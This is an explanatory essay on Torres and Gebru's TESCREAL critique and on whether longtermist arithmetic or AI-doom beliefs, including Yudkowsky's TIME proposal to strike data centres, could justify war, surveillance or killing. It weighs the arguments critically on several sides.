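# Torres and Gebru on whether longtermism and AI doom can justify extreme action

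## Who Torres and Gebru are and what they mean by TESCREAL

TESCREAL is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced in 2023 for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas explain why technology companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Torres goes further in solo essays, warning that people who believe AI is about to destroy humanity, or that an immense future is at stake, could come to accept war, mass surveillance or killing to prevent disaster. Effective altruists and rationalists, whom the warning mainly concerns, reply that Torres misreads their philosophy and their conduct.

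Torres is a philosopher and historian who studies human extinction. They belonged to the community now called longtermist for about a decade, then broke with its views around 2019. Torres dates the word "longtermism" to 2017. Before then, the same people described their work as reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a July 2023 live event with Torres and Gebru, Torres admits that as a member they were "a bit oblivious" to how far the attitudes of the old eugenics movement survived in the community.

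Gebru calls herself a technologist, and she studies the harm that AI systems do to people now. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), a profile from Stanford University's AI institute, describes how she researched bias in facial recognition at Microsoft and later co-led a Google team on AI ethics. Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which aims to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research. Unlike Torres, she has never studied futurist philosophy professionally, and she told the 2023 audience that she reads it only when she absolutely has to.

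### The seven ideologies

Most of the dates in the table come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to Gebru and Torres's work.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance body and mind radically, and in the end become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word in 1957; the modern movement dates from the late 1980s |
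| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with free markets leading the way | Max More and Tom Morrow's Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI will begin to improve itself and soon outrun human understanding | An extropian coined the name in 1991; Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller spread the idea |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and sentient AI should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
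| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and careful reasoning can show how to do the most good with given resources | The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, 2011, around William MacAskill and Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Hilary Greaves; the name dates from 2017 |

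The argument about extreme action depends on longtermism, which has weaker and stronger versions. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes MacAskill's modest definition, that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". A person can accept that and still give most of their money to malaria nets. Stronger versions rank the far future above nearly everything else. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that one may ignore the effects of the first 100, or even 1,000, years when evaluating actions.

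The stronger versions of longtermism rely on arithmetic. Many longtermists compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, minds running as computer simulations. On that estimate, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10⁵⁰ would count for as much as saving 100 million lives.

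The seven ideologies in TESCREAL overlap considerably. At the Truthdig event, Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, singularitarianism a version of it, and cosmism "transhumanism on steroids". Gebru volunteered that the first four ideologies are transhumanist, while rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism do not have to be, though in her experience longtermists seem very much like transhumanists. She sees a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven. Torres agreed about the influence of utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one producing the most welfare, but added that nobody has to be a utilitarian to be an effective altruist or a longtermist.

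### The argument of the 2024 paper

Torres and Gebru began using the acronym for convenience while drafting a paper on the origins of the AGI race, because they found they had to list several movements after nearly every person's name. Their example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, works closely with the cosmist Goertzel, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*.

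Gebru and Torres start from an engineering problem. Engineers can test a program that detects a crop disease because they know what it is for, but AGI has no specific purpose, and its builders do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the entrepreneur Peter Voss describes it as a computer with the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, and they ask why so many people treat building one as an obvious goal.

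In their paper's abstract, Gebru and Torres trace the framework behind the goal to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025) sets out the steps in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First-wave eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, so that people with traits it prized had more and people it judged unfit had fewer. Second-wave eugenics followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

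The paper then gives four grounds for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle:

1. They share an ancestry in first-wave eugenics, by way of transhumanism, and their present-day communities overlap.
2. They share an eschatology, a doctrine of last things. Technology will bring either paradise or extinction, and AGI decides which.
3. The discriminatory attitudes of the first wave persist among them. The evidence is a set of statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whose work Jaiswal describes as scientific racism.
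4. They have great influence in the technology industry, through donors and investors who hold some of the views.

These grounds differ in strength, and the funding is the easiest to check. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's research institute, $30 million from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, and $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies towards the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. The ancestry is also well documented for transhumanism. The link is much weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty, and an idea's ancestry is weak evidence of what its holders believe now. Second-wave advocates deny that they share the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this denial, relying on the third ground, which treats quotations from prominent individuals as representative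 of communities of thousands.

After describing the ideologies, Torres and Gebru argue that the race for AGI produces systems that are unsafe because they have no defined scope. They say it also consumes large amounts of energy, and so much data that developers cannot document what they have collected. They also argue that talk of machines that think or feel draws attention away from the companies responsible, including for their treatment of workers. For example, some of the Kenyans who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters were paid as little as $1.32 an hour.

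The last harm concerns the word "safety". If the great danger is a future machine that might kill everyone, a company working on that machine can present itself as humanity's protector. Torres and Gebru accuse such companies of "simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability" (quoted in Jaiswal). Because of the engineering problem described at the start, they recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks and develop safety protocols for those tasks.

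Violence is barely part of this argument. Globaia's guide, which cites the paper section by section, includes one relevant remark, that Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on "rogue" data centers if nothing else will stop AGI. The remark refers to his 2023 TIME article, whose meaning is disputed. Neither Jaiswal's summary nor Globaia's guide attributes to the paper a prediction that believers will turn violent.

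### What Gebru has said about AI doom

Gebru herself objects that talk of an AI apocalypse takes money and attention from real problems and makes them worse. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an opinion piece for WIRED, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems, all in the name of safety. She ends by asking readers to free their imagination from both "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few" and Silicon Valley's promised utopia. Her counterexample is Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a licence that gives Māori the first benefit from their own data.

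Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she first heard the idea more than ten years earlier, from an acquaintance who had returned from an effective altruism conference. The acquaintance said that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wanting to wipe out humanity made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people will live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore it at the time because the people who believed it were on the fringe of her field. By 2023 they were funding some of the field's largest companies, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

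In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres writes in the first person singular of a fear that true believers themselves "could actually do something that causes serious harm to others".

### Why doomers and accelerationists share a label

The bundle includes people who attack each other in public. Some are what critics call AI doomers, an often unfriendly label for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky is the best known of them. Others are accelerationists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who hold that delaying AI itself causes deaths. Torres argues that both camps want the same future, in which people become digital, live indefinitely and settle space, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page on the paper, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists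 have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

This is a fair description of what the camps hope for, but it works less well as an explanation of the AGI race. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres argues that the race comes from the movement's belief that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity "must build AGI as quickly as possible" while keeping it under control. Torres does not share this belief. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, gives a similar explanation, that fear of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. That fits the founders of several AI companies but not Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely. Because people with the same vision of paradise can favor either racing or stopping, the label cannot be used to predict which they will favor.

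### One movement or several?

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, has made the fullest case against the grouping in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to the movement. The essay first grants that the concept describes something real. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can disagree so sharply about AI only because they both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant listening to the two parties would notice mainly what they share, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of the quarrel.

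Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as a believer in the rest, which is like inferring a Democrat's tax policy from her belief in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or to colonise space.

Gebru and Torres concede in the paper that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". That exempts an engineer who has never heard of cosmism, but not Brennan's effective altruist, because they apply "TESCREAList" to people who in their judgment endorse any or all of the seven ideologies. Torres has also called the bundle "a cohesive entity" running from the late 1980s to the present. Their case for cohesion rests heavily on people like Bostrom, whose half a dozen affiliations are good evidence of a network but poor evidence about someone who gives a tenth of her salary to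 buy malaria nets.

In a harsher critique for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank friendly to human enhancement, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. The conspiracy charge goes too far, since the shared founders and the grants are on the public record. Their point about tenets is stronger, because extropians wanted free markets rather than governments to steer the future, while Yudkowsky, whom Globaia counts among the extropians, now wants states to halt a whole line of research. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong responded with ridicule, saying "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

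Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its story. Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about omissions.

Torres's warning about violence could hold even if the term TESCREAL were abandoned. It requires only that some people think ordinary moral limits can be overridden, either because they give the far future overwhelming weight or because they are convinced that AI will soon kill everyone. These people need not care about cosmism or have any link to Galton. Similarly, proof that the seven movements share origins and donors would not show that any of them permits killing.

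## Does longtermism imply that mass harm can be justified?

Torres's argument that longtermism could excuse killing relies on the sums that longtermists do with future lives. Torres made it in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which the magazine published in July 2021, and again that October in *Against longtermism*, an essay for Aeon. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

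1. The future could hold an enormous number of people. The estimates that Torres cites start at 10¹⁴, a low figure from Greaves and MacAskill, and reach Bostrom's 10⁵⁸.
2. A life that might begin in the far future counts for as much as one already under way, so preventing it is as great a loss as ending one.
3. Value adds up, and an uncertain gain counts in proportion to its probability.
4. The right act is the one with the greatest expected value, whatever it does to people along the way.

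If all four are true, any harm to people now alive can be outweighed by a reduction in the risk of extinction, and that reduction can be minute. This leads to the question in Current Affairs: if the end is a paradise of 10⁵⁸ posthumans, "would any means be off-limits?" In the Salon essay *Understanding “longtermism”*, Torres (2022) describes the practical implication as a duty to do "whatever it takes" (Torres's phrase, not a longtermist's) to survive long enough to colonise space.

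Torres leaves step 4 mostly unstated, and the argument fails without it. Greaves and MacAskill write that if 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people. Torres imagines them choosing between two buttons, one for each option, and says they would have to flip a coin. That follows from the first three steps, but both buttons do good and neither kills anyone. A few lines later, Torres writes that on Bostrom's larger numbers the right thing is "to sacrifice billions of living human beings". Sacrificing people is different from failing to help them, and someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die can accept the first three steps and reject the conclusion.

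Much of the Aeon essay is about neglect. Torres says that on the cosmic view, a climate disaster that cut the population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would matter about as much as a toe stubbed at age two matters to a 90-year-old man. This charge is easier to support than the charge of violence, because longtermists openly argue for spending scarce charitable money on other things.

### What Bostrom wrote

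Torres relies mainly on Bostrom for the charge of violence. The passage on force comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), in a section about keeping "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a huge range of objects atom by atom. Designs for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, other laboratories will soon have assemblers, and a reliable defence is much harder to build than the weapon. He hopes most countries would agree to restrict and monitor the technology. He thinks the others should be pressured to join, and forced to if persuasion fails.

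Bostrom limits this permission to cases where inaction would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability" and the force is "no greater than is necessary". He suggests the attackers might even pay compensation, since most people in the attacked country would bear little blame for their leaders' decisions.

In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to critics, Torres says that Bostrom endorses preemptive war "to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization". This describes Bostrom's example poorly, because the alternative to war in it is the death of everyone on Earth. The description has some basis, though, since Bostrom also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster. The example doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people either, since many people who accept killing in self-defence would accept a strike to save those already alive. It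 is more worrying that the attacking country would have to kill people on the basis of a forecast. Bostrom says that a government's mere decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation counts as "an act of aggression", and that waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger is "decidedly not an option".

Bostrom wrote the passage on tiny reductions in risk in 2013. He supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which at a century each makes 10¹⁶ lives. Removing a millionth of a percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. He also considered a far larger estimate, 10⁵⁴, which includes minds in computer simulations, and gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Even then, he wrote, removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.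 (His figures multiply out to an even larger number.) Torres quotes this accurately, but Bostrom's conclusion is about philanthropy. He says donors should not "fritter" their altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists, called harsh language.

On surveillance, Torres cites Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what a civilisation could do if some invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction, for example by making a nuclear weapon with a microwave oven. One option he explores is to monitor everybody on the planet closely enough to stop an attacker in time. Some defenders call this a thought experiment, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of the field's methods, found clear policy recommendations in Bostrom's writing on the subject.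 Torres's wording in *Current Affairs*, that Bostrom thinks preemptive violence and global surveillance "should remain options", is fair.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, accused Torres of taking such quotations out of context. Torres reprinted much of her critique in *A Harmful Idea* and rebutted it line by line. Two of her examples are valid. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but omits the words "for standard utilitarians" from the start of his sentence. Torres also quotes him as saying that a collapse from which humanity recovers would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, Bostrom adds that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

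Torres answers that the criticism is aimed at a view, whoever holds it, and that the words "unimaginably bad" do "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's theory. Torres has a point about the second quotation. The missing line makes Bostrom sound less callous, but it doesn't limit what people may do to avoid the worse of two unimaginably bad outcomes. Omitting "for standard utilitarians" weakens Torres's case more, because step 4 is a utilitarian assumption and Bostrom was saying what follows for people who make it. Bostrom's own rule in *Existential Risks* is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, and he warns that it is only a rule of thumb, since "there clearly are other moral objectives".

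### Bombing Germany

In the Aeon essay, Torres borrows an example from *Here Be Dragons*, a 2016 book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. He has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström says a president who accepts Bostrom's argument and can do the arithmetic may decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

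Germany has roughly 80 million people. Whether the bombing comes out ahead depends on how many lives the president thinks are at stake:

| Lives at stake | Expected loss at one in a million | Compared with 80 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone now alive) | 8,000 | 10,000 times smaller |
| 10¹⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's low figure) | 100 million | 1.25 times larger |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's figure for life on Earth) | 10 billion | 125 times larger |

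The bombing breaks even, in expectation, only if 80 trillion lives are at stake. That is ten thousand times the present population, so the case for the bombing depends almost entirely on counting future people. A president who counted only the living would be killing 80 million people to save an expected 8,000, and could see that this was wrong without any rule against murder.

Torres therefore attacks step 2 as well as the missing moral limits. In a thought experiment from *A Harmful Idea*, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, while Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If all that matters is the total amount of welfare, their acts are morally equivalent, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres thinks that torturing Suzy could never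 be permissible, because people who are never conceived cannot suffer or miss anything.

Balwit disagrees with Torres about the unborn. She asks readers to imagine everyone on Earth discovering that they are sterile, and says there would be a loss beyond the grief of the living, because nobody would be left to enjoy music or a joke. Torres replies, "No, there wouldn't." Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and every position has consequences that most people find hard to accept, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing out that the other's view sounds strange.

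The president's calculation also omits the risk that a full-scale nuclear attack on a large European country could start a wider war. If the attack raised the chance of extinction by more than one in a million, a longtermist should refuse to launch it. This is sound advice, but the reasoning is chilling. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the deaths of 80 million Germans count no more than a change of one in 125 million in the probability of extinction, so almost the only reason to spare them is that killing them would endanger everyone else.

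Häggström has objected to Torres's use of his work. He wrote the example to warn politicians against taking Bostrom's argument literally as a guide to policy, and he is broadly in favour of longtermism. In a response to the Current Affairs essay, collected in *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he complained that Torres had repeatedly cited him in a way that gives the "misleading impression" that he opposes longtermism. He wrote that he had raised this with Torres at length in 2020 and met with no sympathy. The Aeon essay does mention that he otherwise speaks well of longtermism, which Torres finds perplexing. Häggström's complaint is about how his own position is presented and doesn't dispute the arithmetic. If anything, the worry is more serious coming from a supporter, though his example also shows that a longtermist can recognise what the arithmetic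 implies and refuse to act on it.

### Side constraints and Pascal's mugging

The most direct reply to Torres is to deny step 4. Many moral theories contain side constraints, which are rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people, that good consequences do not override. Longtermism in MacAskill's modest sense is compatible with them, since a person can make the far future a key priority and still hold that nobody may murder for it, just as a doctor can devote her life to curing cancer without thinking she may experiment on prisoners. Several longtermist organisations warn their readers against doing harm for good ends. Current Affairs grants in half a sentence that some longtermists have proposed constraints, then returns immediately to Bostrom. That is too brief, because the argument fails for anyone who accepts such a constraint.

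Some longtermists rely instead on moral uncertainty, the idea that people who are unsure which ethical theory is true should give weight to several. In practice this discourages acts that look good on one theory and monstrous on the rest. But it prevents the bombing of Germany only if the ban on killing works as a veto, rather than being weighed against the expected loss of life. Suppose the president gives only a 1 per cent chance to the view that future lives count fully, and multiplies the loss by that chance. The expected loss falls from 10 billion lives to 100 million, which is still more than the population of Germany.

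Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, discussed both surveillance and mass murder in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), his reply to a short book in which Torres had made the same case before the magazine essays. He agreed with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argued that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them. On surveillance, he thinks Bostrom is wrong about where the danger comes from. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI come mainly from states and large companies, so watching every individual would add little safety and greatly reduce liberty. This is a sensible objection to the policy, but if individuals became the main threat, the same weighing of safety against liberty could favour surveillance.

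Belfield says that justifying mass murder is a classic objection to every theory that judges acts by their results, and that longtermism does not have to rest on such a theory. He adds that other ethical views also permit terrible acts in sufficiently extreme cases. He is right that the problem is old, but longtermism changes its scale. A traditional utilitarian who counts only living people needs a large, probable benefit to justify a massacre, while one who counts 10¹⁶ future people needs only a benefit too small and unlikely to measure.

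Philosophers call the problem with tiny probabilities Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, which is the best known, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a minuscule chance of the reward is worth more than the wallet's contents, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The story is meant to show that something has gone wrong with Pascal's reasoning. Bostrom thus published a warning against the method that Torres accuses him of following. Several philosophers have since written about "fanaticism", their name for letting tiny chances of vast value dominate every decision. Most treat it as a problem, although at least one has defended it.

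Careful readers who recognise the paradox have reason to distrust any argument of this form, but because no one has solved it, they don't know at what probability the distrust should begin. Torres adds to the difficulty by noting that some physicists have speculated about escaping into neighbouring universes, in which case the number of future people could be infinite and the calculation should include that. This weakens step 3 more than it helps the case about violence. Once every act has some chance of an infinite payoff, bombing Germany and leaving it alone both have infinite expected value, so we can no longer use the method to choose between them.

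Belfield also denies that the real probabilities are tiny. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. These figures are far larger than the mugger's, but they apply to what whole governments might achieve. A single donor or official who slightly improves the odds of a treaty still has only a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

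### From a theory to a true believer

Effective altruists often reply that real people do not act on arguments that lead to extreme conclusions. Some say that if they actually had to choose between the living and the far future, they would abandon the reasoning before it led them to commit an atrocity. Brennan's complaint that Torres mistakes shared premises for shared beliefs applies here too. Balwit adds that philosophers regularly discuss killing people in trolley problems, and nobody worries that they will do it.

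In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers. Torres has called this a defence of white supremacy. Balwit points out that while writing the thesis, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty out of a graduate student's income of about $20,000 a year. In practice, other things are not equal, because a donation saves far more lives in a poor country. Torres welcomes the donations but says they are irrelevant, arguing that a theory that implies we should kill babies has "gone seriously wrong" even if practical reasons always happen to stop us.

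Torres is right to judge a theory by what it implies. The four steps together do imply that mass killing could be right, and a list of charitable donations does not refute that, though Balwit is right about how to judge Beckstead himself. But longtermism as MacAskill defines it does not include step 4, and many longtermists reject that step. Bostrom defends force against a probable catastrophe and leaves mass surveillance open as a possibility, but he, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord do not recommend killing innocent people for a one-in-a-million gain in any of the passages that Torres quotes.

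Torres, however, fears a reader who takes these authors' numbers more seriously than they do. The promise to get off the train is a weak safeguard against such a person, because it rests on a feeling, and feelings differ. The movement teaches its members to distrust their intuitions about large numbers, and to help distant strangers even when it feels less rewarding, so it has already told them that a feeling is a poor reason to ignore a calculation. Singer shares some of this concern. In a passage that Torres quotes, he credits Torres with showing that longtermism can supply "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds. A firm ban on killing would do more to restrain true believers, because they would not first have to find the flaw in the arithmetic.

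Still, hardly anyone has a complete principle for where to stop. Most people who believe in self-defence or just wars could not say how many innocent deaths a victory is worth, and they do not become murderers as a result. Longtermism could inspire a fanatic, but so could other causes. Religions and revolutionary movements have also promised paradise, and some of their followers have killed for it. To show that longtermism is unusually dangerous, Torres would need evidence about how longtermists behave, which thought experiments cannot provide.

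The focus on the far future may also miss the people with the most pressing reason to act. Lowering a risk to eight billion living people by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, about the population of Germany. Someone with no firm rule against killing, who is convinced that AI will soon kill everyone and thinks that violence would lower the odds by more than one percentage point, can justify killing 80 million people without counting any future people. They can agree with Torres about Suzy and the unborn, and reject the first two steps entirely.

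## Did Yudkowsky's TIME article call for extreme action?

In TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky set out what he thinks governments should do about the danger from AI. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, appeared on the same day as an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought a pause would be better than nothing but did not sign the letter. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI with anything like current methods, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years.

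Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should make clear that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that the allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

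This is an extreme policy, and Yudkowsky has called it "extraordinary". But he addressed it to governments and did not ask private citizens to attack anything. He also argued from the lives of people who already exist, and the article doesn't mention posthumans, space colonies or trillions of future people. He quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had just lost her first tooth, and wrote that with such a ban "maybe Nina will live".

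### The "viable reproductive population"

Torres saw the article as a turning point. In Truthdig they recalled that when they first criticised longtermism, nobody in the movement was calling for preemptive violence, and the writers who entertained the idea had little influence over politicians. By 2023, they wrote, the worry was "no longer hypothetical", because Yudkowsky, a leading figure, had asked governments to threaten strikes that could set off a nuclear war, and a TED conference, major podcasts and a Republican congressman were giving him an audience. Torres also supplied a reason for risking nuclear war that Yudkowsky had not stated in the article: such a war would probably leave some people alive, while an uncontrolled AGI would not.

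Yudkowsky confirmed this reasoning three days later, when someone on social media asked him how many people are "allowed to die to prevent AGI". He replied that enough people should survive to form a "viable reproductive population, with room to spare", living near one another and able to feed themselves. If so, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres notes that a viable population might be as small as 150 people, or 40,000 on a more conservative estimate. Torres subtracts 40,000 from the world population at the time, 8,054,000,000, and concludes that Yudkowsky would accept 8,053,960,000 deaths to preserve the chance of reaching the stars.

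Yudkowsky later deleted the post because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. He makes a point of answering even absurd hypothetical questions honestly.

Yudkowsky was asked for the greatest loss worth accepting, and naming that limit doesn't mean he proposed reaching it. A mother who says she would give up everything she owns to save her child is not planning to become homeless. Torres's subtraction also ignores the words "with room to spare". Still, accepting Yudkowsky's limit requires strong beliefs. A war with 40,000 survivors would kill 99.9995 per cent of humanity. Someone who cares only about people now alive should prefer that war to AGI only if the chance of AGI killing everyone is higher than 99.9995 per cent. Torres, in a 2025 paper, gives Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the expected deaths from AGI come to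 7.65 billion, about 400 million fewer than in the war. So the answer makes sense only for someone who is almost perfectly certain of doom, or who gives great weight to the descendants who might reach the stars. Torres is right to find longtermism in the post, though it is absent from the article.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear powers

On 31 March, Yudkowsky added a clarification to the TIME article. He wrote that he had not suggested attacking anyone with nuclear weapons, and that the taboo against using them first "continues to make sense to me". Under his proposal, the allies would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. Its owner might retaliate with nuclear ones, but Yudkowsky argued that the allies should not back down merely because the owner threatened to.

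The article's wording supports Yudkowsky, and people who say that he proposed to nuke data centres are wrong. Torres acknowledges that he means conventional strikes, but asks what difference this makes if a nuclear war follows and kills over eight billion people. The distinction matters somewhat, because the attackers would choose a target and a weapon that need not kill many people, and the other government could avoid the war by shutting down its cluster or by not retaliating. But the distinction would not help the people killed in the retaliation, and a government that foresees retaliation when it attacks shares responsibility for it.

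Torres also calls the proposal "eerily similar" to Häggström's story of the president who bombs Germany. The resemblance is slight, because the president sets out to kill a whole population over a one-in-a-million danger, whereas Yudkowsky would destroy a building, after a warning, over a danger he thinks is nearly certain.

Yudkowsky considers the warning important because he believes wars often start when one country misjudges what another will fight over. He adds that the allies should announce their intentions even if they are wrong about the danger, since they would act on their belief either way. That is a good reason for frankness, but if the allies were wrong, they would bomb a nuclear power, and risk its response, over a computer cluster that threatened nobody.

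Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. His precedent for attacking a country that hasn't signed is Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. This is a weaker precedent than he suggests. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and historians still disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to pursue it in secret.

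### Who would enforce Torres's moratorium?

Brennan thinks Torres has mistaken ordinary statecraft for something peculiar to TESCREAL. Almost anything that one nuclear power does to another affects the risk of nuclear war. Helping Ukraine may have made Vladimir Putin more likely to use nuclear weapons, for example, but that doesn't mean NATO should have refused to help. Brennan concludes that Yudkowsky's reasoning is "no different" from calculations that policymakers have made since 1945.

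Governments do weigh nuclear war against other dangers, but "no different" is too strong. NATO countries armed Ukraine but took care not to bomb Russia themselves. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American officials considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Yudkowsky wants countries to commit in advance to directly attacking a nuclear power's own territory, a step leaders have usually tried hard to avoid.

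Brennan's other reply is harder to answer. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan has no idea how anyone would enforce it "without the threat of some form of military intervention". Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about his critics in a first clarification, on 30 March 2023. He cited George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein, and wrote that politics depends on force and that honest writers admit it. He said an effective treaty may mean "sanctions that will starve families", or a war. He thought people who punished him for being frank about this were encouraging others to hide it.

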